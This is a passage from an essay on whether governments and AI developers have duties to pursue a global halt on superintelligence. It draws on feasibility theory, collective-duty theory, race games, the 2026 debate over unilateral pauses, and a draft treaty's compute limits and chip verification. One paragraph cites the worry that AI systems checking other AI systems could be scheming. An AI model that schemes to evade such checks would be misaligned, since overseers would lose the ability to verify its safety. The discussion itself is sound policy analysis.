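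Lawford-Smith assesses feasibility on the condition that the agent tries, so that nobody can escape a duty by being unwilling. The agent's own motivation therefore doesn't count, but other people's motivation does, as a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in while he refuses. By the same rule, a government that says "nobody will agree to a halt" may count its rivals' unwillingness as an obstacle, but not its own.

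Awkwardly, this means that two governments that both intend to refuse can each say correctly that a halt is barely feasible for it, although they would succeed if both tried. Lawford-Smith more or less accepts this. She counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not uncoordinated crowds. A fruit-pickers' union can save a vineyard's grapes before they rot, but one willing picker among many unwilling ones cannot. She does not want ending world poverty to count as feasible just because each country could take steps that would end it if the rest did the same. Southwood objects that many political questions are precisely about whether a disunited collection of people can unite. If he is right, estimating feasibility for each government separately may leave out what matters most about a global halt.

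Some hard constraints are also temporary. Someone who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class. Similarly, a treaty that depends on an inspection device nobody has invented may be strictly impossible this year but merely difficult in five years. Treating the missing device like a law of physics makes a halt look more hopeless than it is, and treating it as a lack of political will makes a halt look easier than it is.

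The usual objection to conditional accounts is that some people can't try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and sees someone drowning among harmless ones. He would certainly save the person if he tried, but his phobia prevents him from trying. Gilabert responds by adding that the agent must be able to try.

Wiens (2014) thinks the binary test is too permissive. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, he cites Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases. Ghosh was talking about technology and economic growth, and clearly did not mean that larger cuts would break a law of nature. So in ordinary speech, at least, economic and political obstacles can make something flatly infeasible.

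Wiens adapts an economic model, the production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its labour, capital and techniques. He extends it to everything that political change requires, including institutions and motivation. A change is feasible only if people could build up, from what they have now, the resources it requires. Suppose a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to obtain any one of these but not all of them, because using resources to obtain one leaves fewer for the others.

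Unlike Lawford-Smith, Wiens counts the agent's own motivation as a limit, and he denies that such limits are always shameful. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even conscientious people may be too afraid to go first. He thinks the collapse of economic cooperation between the world wars is a likely example. This is probably the best argument for treating political difficulty as inability, because a government that would gladly halt but fears halting alone does not have a shameful motive like Bill's.

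Yet inspections and guarantees can sometimes relieve that fear, and Wiens allows that people can invest resources now to have more later. He also doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. On his view, a global halt may well be infeasible, but that would be very hard to establish.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants a global halt and only one rival matters. It needs a domestic law, the rival's agreement and a working verification method. The numbers are invented. Each is the chance that the government meets one requirement if it tries and has already met the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance of meeting all three.

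| Requirement | Chance today | Chance after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rival's agreement | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Working verification | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.225 |

A halt passes the binary test in both columns and probably fails Brennan and Southwood's test in both, since even 22.5% is hardly "reasonably likely". Asking only whether a halt is feasible would therefore reveal no change, although preparation has made it two and a half times as likely.

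The answer also depends on who the agent is. The 0.5 for the domestic law reflects the chance that legislators refuse. If the agent is the whole state, including the legislature, their reluctance no longer counts, and today's figure doubles from 0.09 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A forecast must also include the chance that the government tries at all. If that chance is one in five, the forecast for today is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. A critic who cites these odds of under 2% to show that the government has no duty is treating the government's own reluctance as an excuse.

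Wiens's warning about competing demands applies here too. Suppose the concessions that win over the rival also anger voters, reducing the chance of passing the law from 0.5 to 0.2. The overall chance after preparation is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as before preparation.

### Dynamic duties

Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duty" for a duty to expand what one will be able to do. Such a duty applies when a worthwhile goal is out of reach because of constraints that can change. The government in the example is unlikely to secure a halt today, but it can pay for inspection technology and find out what its rival would accept. If a halt would do more harm than good, the government has no duty to take either step. Gilabert wants to avoid the mistakes of both the naive idealist, who ignores the odds of success, and the conservative realist, who treats them as fixed.

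Even a very small chance of success can be enough to create a duty to try. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. Nobody would say the father is *able* to draw it, since his chance is 1 in 52, but he must obviously pick a card. He loses nothing by picking one, however, and has no better option. In Gilabert's other example, which is closer to politics, strikers must choose between demanding a 20% raise, which they are very unlikely to get, and a 10% raise, which they are very likely to get. If they are desperately poor, they have good reason to settle for the safer demand.

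Adding values to the worked example shows how a duty to prepare for a goal can exist without a duty to attempt it. The values, which are also invented, are 100 for a successful halt and −10 for a failed attempt.

- Attempt today: 0.09 × 100 − 0.91 × 10 = −0.1
- Attempt after preparation: 0.225 × 100 − 0.775 × 10 = 14.75

The government should not attempt a halt today, because it can expect a slight loss. But it should be willing to spend up to 14.75 on preparation that is certain to work, or about 7.4 on preparation with an even chance of working, provided it drops the attempt if the preparation fails.

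If a halt might save humanity, this kind of calculation seems to justify almost any expense for almost any chance of success. Lawford-Smith thinks an unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, and excludes only outcomes that have no chance of happening. But money spent preparing for a halt can't go to other projects that might save humanity, so multiplying a small chance by a huge benefit can't determine how much to spend. Hamlin makes a similar point about the cost of research on a vaccine for a disease that nobody yet knows how to eradicate.

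Trying to meet a standard that people will never meet can also do harm. Estlund defends such standards, but warns that pursuing them "can be wasteful or even disastrous". Part of an ideal may do damage without the rest. For instance, the best institutions for nearly impartial people might offer victims no compensation, because claiming it encourages selfish habits of thought. Among people as they are, a lack of compensation could be a disaster. Likewise, a domestic ban is one component of a global halt, but without the rival's agreement it may not bring even a third of the benefit. This is a reason to begin with preparations that would be useful even without a halt, rather than with a ban that makes sense only if everyone joins. Better inspection methods, for example, could support many more limited agreements.

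Wiens would go further and stop using distant ideals as targets, because people know too little about what lies on the way to them. He would start from failures people can already identify and choose remedies that leave room for later progress. Carey points out that caution is also risky, because pessimistic forecasts can lead people to settle for a modest goal that makes a better one harder to reach.

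It is hard to say when anyone has fulfilled a dynamic duty. Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, distinguish a duty to achieve an outcome from a duty to pursue it, which an agent can fulfil without succeeding. If a government owes its people a serious research programme on verification, it fulfils that duty by running one, even if the rival never signs an agreement. But if it owes them whatever would make a halt possible, there will nearly always be something more to do. It can reasonably stop when further effort would improve the chance of a halt too little to justify the effort, although people will disagree about when that is.

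The duty also lapses if the goal becomes hopeless. Southwood and Wiens imagine that a repressive regime will stone a woman to death in twelve hours and that outsiders know they have no chance of saving her. The outsiders can't rationally try to save her, because trying means intending to give oneself some chance of success. They also can't approximate saving her, as someone driving at 65 approximates keeping to a limit of 60. A dynamic duty doesn't apply either, because they won't be able to rescue her later. Southwood and Wiens think that people may still have a duty to devote themselves to her cause.

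A target is hopeless in this sense only if people know that they would fail however long they tried, and a global halt does not meet that condition. It is less clear whether anyone can approximate a halt. If the danger grows steadily with the speed of development, slowing development achieves part of what a halt would. But if a single system anywhere could cause the catastrophe, a halt that all but one developer observed might achieve very little.

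A dynamic duty has no obvious end, so a government can also appear to fulfil it by announcing talks and studies year after year without making progress. One check is whether the work is reducing any of the obstacles. If inspection methods are no better and the rival is no more willing than before, the government needs a different plan.

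## Models and argument: what one actor owes when the others will not stop

David Estlund imagines a patient who will die unless one surgeon, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. Neither can do the other's job. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will still die, but in agony. Both surgeons are going golfing, and each would go even if the other stayed to help. Estlund asks whether anyone has done wrong.

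Slice has no duty to operate if Patch won't stitch the wound, since surgery alone would only make the patient's death more painful. Patch has no duty to be there either if Slice won't operate, since there will be no wound to close. But the patient dies while two people who together could have saved him play golf, and it is hard to accept that neither is at fault.

An AI developer in a race can make Slice's excuse. It can say that it would gladly halt if the others did, but they won't, so halting alone would do no good and might do harm. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, Slice would have gone golfing whatever Patch did, so Patch's absence is not why he stayed away. The developer might or might not carry on even if the others halted. Second, cutting without stitching is certainly harmful, while close observers of the AI industry disagree about whether one developer's halt would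 be harmful, useless or mildly helpful.

### Who wrongs the patient?

Slice and Patch could have saved him between them, but it is hard to say that they wrong him together. A duty needs someone to have it, and two golfers who have never agreed on anything can't deliberate or decide as a pair. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins finds it plausible that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. She calls such groups collectives, and a hospital is one, but Slice and Patch are not.

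Companies and states are collectives, so they can have duties, but the frontier AI developers taken together are not a collective, because no board or vote commits them all. On Collins's view, then, "the developers ought to halt" does not yet give anyone a duty. If duties also require ability, no single developer can take on the group's duty either. So nobody seems to be responsible in the situations where people most need to act together.

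Collins fills the gap with collectivization duties. Slice can't save the patient alone, but he can ring Patch and suggest that they operate together, and Patch can do the same. Each has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can carry out the rescue, and once the group exists, it has the duty to rescue the patient. If neither surgeon calls, each has done wrong individually, although neither was wrong to refuse to operate alone. For an AI developer, the equivalent of calling might be proposing terms to its rivals, offering to admit inspectors, or asking regulators to let competitors discuss a halt.

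Collins later developed this into a theory of three kinds of group, which Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of Collins's book *Group Duties*. A collective has shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. A coalition has shared goals but no such procedure. Any other set of people is a combination. In a combination, each person should do what is best given what she expects the others to do. In a coalition, she should do her part of a joint plan, presuming that the others will do theirs. So if Slice and Patch are a combination, both may go golfing, but if they are a coalition, both must go to the hospital.

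It isn't obvious which of Collins's three categories the AI developers fit. Several say they want AI to be safe, but that goal is too vague to count as a joint plan, and they disagree about whether a halt would serve it. Presuming that the others will do their part is also risky when some may be bluffing. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that the categories are too tidy and suggests starting from what people know instead. In her example, one of three friends on a trail ride has a bad fall. The other two have no decision procedure, but they can both see what has happened. By this standard, a chief executive who knows that the main rivals would accept a joint halt has much less excuse than one who can only guess.

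Collins (2019) argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. If companies have the same duty, a developer that would like a joint halt ought to say so and specify what evidence would convince it that the others had stopped. This is a much smaller sacrifice than halting. Even a developer that expects every rival to refuse can make the statement, so it can't plead inability.

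Felix Pinkert starts instead from the view that agents ought to do whatever has the best consequences, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015). Neither Slice nor Patch could have helped the patient, given what the other was going to do, so on this view neither did wrong. Pinkert adds that agents must also be ready to cooperate, meaning that they *would* do their part if the others did theirs. Both fail this requirement, because each would have gone golfing even if the other had stayed. If Slice had been waiting in the operating theatre, only Patch would have done wrong.

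Pinkert's requirement distinguishes between developers that behave identically. Two companies may both be training new models as fast as they can, although one would stop if its rivals did and the other would not. But outsiders can't observe what a company would do in other circumstances, and any company can claim to be the cooperative one. That claim is more credible from a company that has already told its rivals how to check up on it.

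A joint halt may be feasible even if developers and states lack joint agency. Zofia Stemplowska argues in *Feasibility: Individual and Collective* (2016) that what people can do depends on whether some incentive would lead them to try and probably succeed. A large enough fee would get both surgeons off the golf course, so saving the patient is feasible for the two of them together, though not for either alone. A global halt would likewise be feasible for developers and states together if some combination of penalties and guarantees would induce them all to stop, though whether anyone can supply those incentives is a separate question.

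A company might accept all this and still object that halting would ruin it. People usually think that morality can't require a person to give up everything she cares about for strangers. Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, denies that states, businesses or non-profits can make the same objection. She considers and rejects two grounds for it: that the duty is too demanding for the group's members, and that it frustrates the group's own permissible deep preferences. She seems right about a company's preferences, but her view is harder to accept about members, because employees who lose their livelihoods are harmed. In any case, an objection about how much the company would lose doesn't support the separate claim that stopping alone would be pointless.

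### Two races that look alike

A simple game shows why a developer might say "we can't halt unless they do". Two developers each choose whether to halt or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The invented numbers below measure how good one developer judges each outcome to be, including any concern it has for the public. The other developer has the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
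|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival halts. Its expected payoffs are:

- Halting: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Halting is better when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If both developers halt, neither has a reason to change course, but the same is true if both race. They could keep racing for years, each getting a value of 2, even though each would stop if it trusted the other to stop.

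Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. The expected payoff of racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. Halting is better only if 4p > 3p + 2, which would require p to be greater than 2. Since p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the developer does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

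A developer in either game is able to halt, and "cannot" means that it would expect to lose by halting. In the assurance game, it expects to lose because it lacks confidence that its rival will halt, and better information can supply that confidence. If inspections raise p, its estimate of the probability that the rival will halt, from 0.5 to 0.7, halting becomes the better choice, though nobody's aims have changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice even if the developer is certain that the rival will halt, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side halts would reduce the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3. That would turn the dilemma into the assurance game above, in which each developer still has to believe that the other is more than two-thirds likely to halt.

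The prisoner's dilemma is a harder practical problem than a race driven only by fear of being left behind, but it gives a developer a weaker excuse. A developer that races only out of that fear passes Pinkert's test, since it would halt if its rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped. It also fears halting alone, perhaps reasonably, but it can't truthfully say that only its rival's conduct prevents it from halting.

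Which game the developers are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is. If superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe no matter who built it, a developer can hardly do better by racing alone than by joining a halt. The 2026 model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues gives a similar result for states. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe but would keep building even if rivals stopped must therefore believe that the company's own system would be much safer than theirs.

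Additional rivals make the assurance game harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to halt, and the halt fails if any one of them races. The chance that all four halt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656. This is just under the 2/3 threshold, so the developer should race even though it is confident that each individual rival will halt.

### A model from 2013

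In these games a developer either halts or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead modeled how far teams would cut back on safety in a race that none could leave. At the time, no company was close to building the kind of system the paper considered, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which is partly a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus that team's level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

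If every team knows every team's capability, it is fairly simple to work out how careful the leading team can be without falling behind. Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up.

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. It will therefore hold back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

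The leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is compatible with the assurance game, where information helps because developers learn about one another's willingness to halt rather than their capabilities.

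The model can't show whether a developer ought to halt, because its teams can't choose to halt. They also can't negotiate, and each makes a single choice, knowing exactly how much speed it must give up for a given amount of safety. Real developers don't know this tradeoff so precisely. The model does explain why a careful company might value its lead. In November 2026, the value of such a lead became the main issue in a public argument about whether a careful company should give it up.

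### Whether a careful company should stop alone

The argument began with Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander is an essayist who supports a global pause and has long written about the dangers of AI. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that worried employees must resign, and that worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. He attributes this view to a growing number of people who fear AI, and complains that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

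Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that lasts for decades if possible. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the rest. When they are about to reach superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and "burn the lead" on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI systems. Just before the others catch up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous, but can't think of much that would be better without a global pause.

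His argument relies on three factual premises: a global pause may well not come in time, the race would go on without the careful company, and a careful company holding the lead would make a good outcome noticeably more likely. If all three are true, stopping alone resembles cutting a patient open without stitching the wound, and no company has a duty to do it. The company must still work for a global pause, try to arrange a smaller one with like-minded rivals, and spend its lead on safety when the time comes. If it used this argument to justify racing and then kept racing once the danger was close, it would lose that justification.

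Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He accepts that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he doubts that reasonable attempts to get companies to stop would hurt Plan C, and expects them to help it on balance. He also thinks that advancing AI capabilities uses up time everyone needs, and that people who leave the major companies while raising the alarm make a difference. If he is right, a company has a duty to stop unless it can justify continuing, and "somebody else would build it" is not sufficient justification.

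Some invented numbers show how much depends on the value of a careful leader. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% after a global halt, 30% if the race continues with the careful company in front, and 15% if it continues without that company. Suppose also that the chance of a global halt is 10% if the careful company keeps going. Its chance of a good outcome if it continues is then:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

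If it stops, and the chance of a global halt becomes g, the chance of a good outcome is:

0.9g + 0.15(1 − g) = 0.15 + 0.75g

Stopping is better only if g is above 0.28, so one company's decision would have to raise the chance of a global halt from 10% to more than 28%, which is a lot to expect. But if having the careful company in front gives only a 20% chance of a good outcome instead of 30%, continuing yields 0.27, and g needs to exceed only 0.16. An increase of six percentage points is more plausible, especially if the company is famous and explains publicly why it stopped. Alexander and Mowshowitz could therefore agree on every moral principle and still disagree about what the company should do.

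The debate is about principles as well as probabilities. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks that in practice it is the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that the bad side won't get there first. He prefers a principle he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because a rival can use the same reasoning just as sincerely. If five companies each think they are the careful one, all five speed up, and none gets the long lead that the plan requires.

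Buterin's factual premise, that a company's confidence in its own virtue is poor evidence that it deserves to win, is plausible. A developer that accepts it has a duty not to race on grounds that any rival could cite. It is less clear that the test requires a developer to halt alone, because "halt if the others halt" could also have good results if everyone followed it. But two developers could both obey that rule and race forever, each waiting for the other to stop, unless one of them stops first.

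*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which he says he favours a pause by all governments first and a pause among the careful companies second. If both fail, he rejects unilateral surrender, just as he wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace finds such comparisons misleading. He imagines a Mexican government that discovers drug cartels arming to overthrow it. A citizens' militia is also arming, and plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. Both sets of analogies fit if their factual assumptions are true. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians from an invader and is unlikely to destroy the country by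 accident. Stopping alone does look like surrender if a careful company's superintelligence would be reasonably safe, but if it would be nearly as dangerous as anyone else's, the company is one more threat, whatever its motives. Pace also shifts the perspective from the racers to an outside government deciding how to treat them. Even if a company were justified in racing, a government might still be right to stop it.

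In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander, mainly because of timing. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He also argues that careful companies can pay for monitoring and delays only because they have a lead and some market power, and that if they stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. On his premises, companies have no duty to stop today, but they do have a duty to take costly precautions and to slow down when a situation becomes risky. His argument gives a company no reason to continue once the danger is close. It also depends on the three-year estimate, which he supports by noting that AI systems lack the robots to survive without people and that training new models takes huge resources. Mechanize, a start-up that builds tools for training AI,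 sponsored the post, though Decker states that this did not affect his views.

Employees cannot decide whether to resign by working out what their company ought to do, since a company can be wrong to race while a particular safety researcher is right to stay. In Collins's theory, members of a collective have duties to use their roles to help it do its duty, and someone who resigns gives up the role. That is a reason for a senior researcher with real influence over training decisions to stay and argue for a halt. A researcher with little influence gives up less by leaving, and may do more good by publicly explaining why they left.

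### A pause that ends if nobody follows

So far the company has had two options, to race or to stop for good. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks that Alexander makes stopping alone look worse than it is by leaving out a third (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). He proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and adapt the definition later as others joined. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of laying them off. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

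The assurance game can be adapted to show why this matters. Suppose the rival will keep racing unless it sees the developer halt, so racing is worth 2. A pause that the rival joins is worth 4. If the rival does not join, the developer resumes and gets 2 − c, where c is the cost of the ground it has lost. With a chance q that the rival joins, pausing is better when:

4q + (2 − c)(1 − q) > 2, or q > c/(2 + c)

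A permanent halt leaves the developer with 0 if the rival does not follow. Here c = 2, and the developer needs a more than 50% chance that the rival will follow. If c is only 0.5 for a short pause, a chance of just over 20% is enough. So a developer that is right to refuse a permanent halt may still have a duty to try a temporary one.

A pause of this kind also changes the rival's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival prefers racing alone, with a payoff of 5, to a joint halt, with a payoff of 4. But it can't race alone for long if the developer that paused will resume. Its choice is then between the joint halt and a race in which it has gained a little ground, worth perhaps 2.5, so it should join. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, because a rival that can pretend to join and train in secret can still get 5.

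Rivals may also doubt that a pause is genuine. In the earlier debate around *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, some people argued that a halt announced by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances, and that it favours the least responsible developers. A temporary pause limits the advantage those developers can gain, but it may be even less convincing. A rival could suspect that a company announced a pause when it had no large training run planned anyway. To convince rivals, the company has to stop something that outsiders know it wanted to do.

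Irving denies that a company's promise to pause if its rivals do is necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until they act. To keep it, the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really paused. Companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence, although some developers have written conditions about their rivals into their safety policies. Announcing that it has stopped training is simpler, but a company that has paused must still judge whether anyone has followed and how long to wait, and it will be under commercial pressure to decide that nobody has.

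Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, suggests a similar sequence for the United States in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

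Lifland assumes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The United States couldn't get those years by giving up its lead, so it would need an agreement with China. His modelling suggests that milder measures would achieve little. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Amodei has committed to trying at Anthropic would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay it by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. Even so, they make it doubtful that a company can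 claim to have partly achieved a halt merely by delaying a model.

If Lifland is right about the time needed, the remaining duty is to pause first and negotiate, with permission to resume if the other side refuses. Amodei's fear that authoritarian powers would end up with AI, which he already expressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is a strong reason against a permanent American halt. It is a weaker reason against a pause that ends if China races, although even a few months could matter if the American lead is short.

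All these proposals would work better if developers and governments had more practice in stopping. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, uses the term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A developer with a dynamic duty to make a joint halt possible could start by building this ability. It can find out how quickly it could stop a training run, what evidence a rival would need that it had stopped, and which employees have the authority to give the order. If it leaves these questions until its rivals agree to stop, it may not be ready to join them.

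### If a joint halt is not the best outcome

*Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imagined dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China pause together, and the opponent keeps answering as if America would pause alone. But some people do object to a joint pause, and the games above can't be used to answer them, because both are built on the assumption that a joint pause is better than a race.

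*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction. It also argues that progress depends in the short run on heavy investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away and make the process hard to restart. On this view, it is better for all developers to race than for all to halt. Each developer is then right to race even if it could stop everyone at will, and has no duty to form a group or signal willingness to halt.

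In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace denies the factual premise. She thinks the risk of a halt lasting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that would be so good for them. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. Racing is justified on wolajacy's grounds only if the delay would be close to permanent. Investment can collapse for years, so a halt might last longer than anyone intended, but that is weak evidence that it would be close to permanent.

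Decker argues, for a different reason, that a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent. He says nobody will ever know for certain that it is solved, because people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems and could never prove that the checkers weren't scheming too. This is a good objection to a halt that can end only with proof. Yet Decker also points out that people can't prove they understand one another's words, and have to be content with communication that is "solved enough". Developers could likewise end a halt once they had met a standard of evidence short of certainty. They would have to agree on that standard before stopping, because a rival that doesn't know what would end the halt has less reason to join it.

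## How far out of reach is a global halt?

The argument from impossibility depends on the premise that no actor can now bring about a global halt. People who say this may mean that nobody could detect forbidden training runs, that the United States and China would never agree, that domestic law would obstruct a halt, or that a halt would collapse before anyone had solved alignment. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

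### What a treaty would have to stop

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a full draft treaty with commentary, so it gives "halt" a fairly exact meaning.

The main limit is on training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. Engineers measure training by the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

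This limit is stricter than a freeze at the current frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and the limit would make it illegal to repeat that run. The researchers set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

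The draft would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Governments would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training across many sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

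A council with only two initial members, the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Its members would cut off chip supplies to countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions on violators. As a last resort, they could use force, including narrowly targeted airstrikes. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it then worked on superintelligence.

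The researchers concede that the political will for this does not exist, and outline a path in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and studying verification. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. Later stages would build up to the full agreement.

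### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could therefore track most new chips from the start.

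This advantage may shrink. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". American export controls give China a strong reason to build it. Once China succeeds, inspectors will depend more on access to Chinese factories and less on a handful of suppliers elsewhere.

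Chips already in use are harder to track. The draft's commentary estimates that intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. At 1,000 chips the prospects are unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Sixteen H100s, used fairly efficiently, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

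- They reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week.
- They reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.
- A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in less than 12 days.
- The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger.

A medium-sized secret site could break the treaty quickly, but with today's methods it would take years to get far beyond the limit, which gives other states time to discover it. A government hiding tens of thousands of its own chips would be a much bigger danger, and the researchers admit that moving declared chips into monitored sites might not give enough assurance that no government is doing this.

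Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables can allow inference while preventing most training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that securely report their own use would make inspection less intrusive. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and the draft reported no significant progress a year later. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

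Intrusive inspection has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities and operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But a nuclear inspector doesn't usually need to see a company's trade secrets or a spy agency's computing work. The draft would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a government might most plausibly hide a forbidden project.

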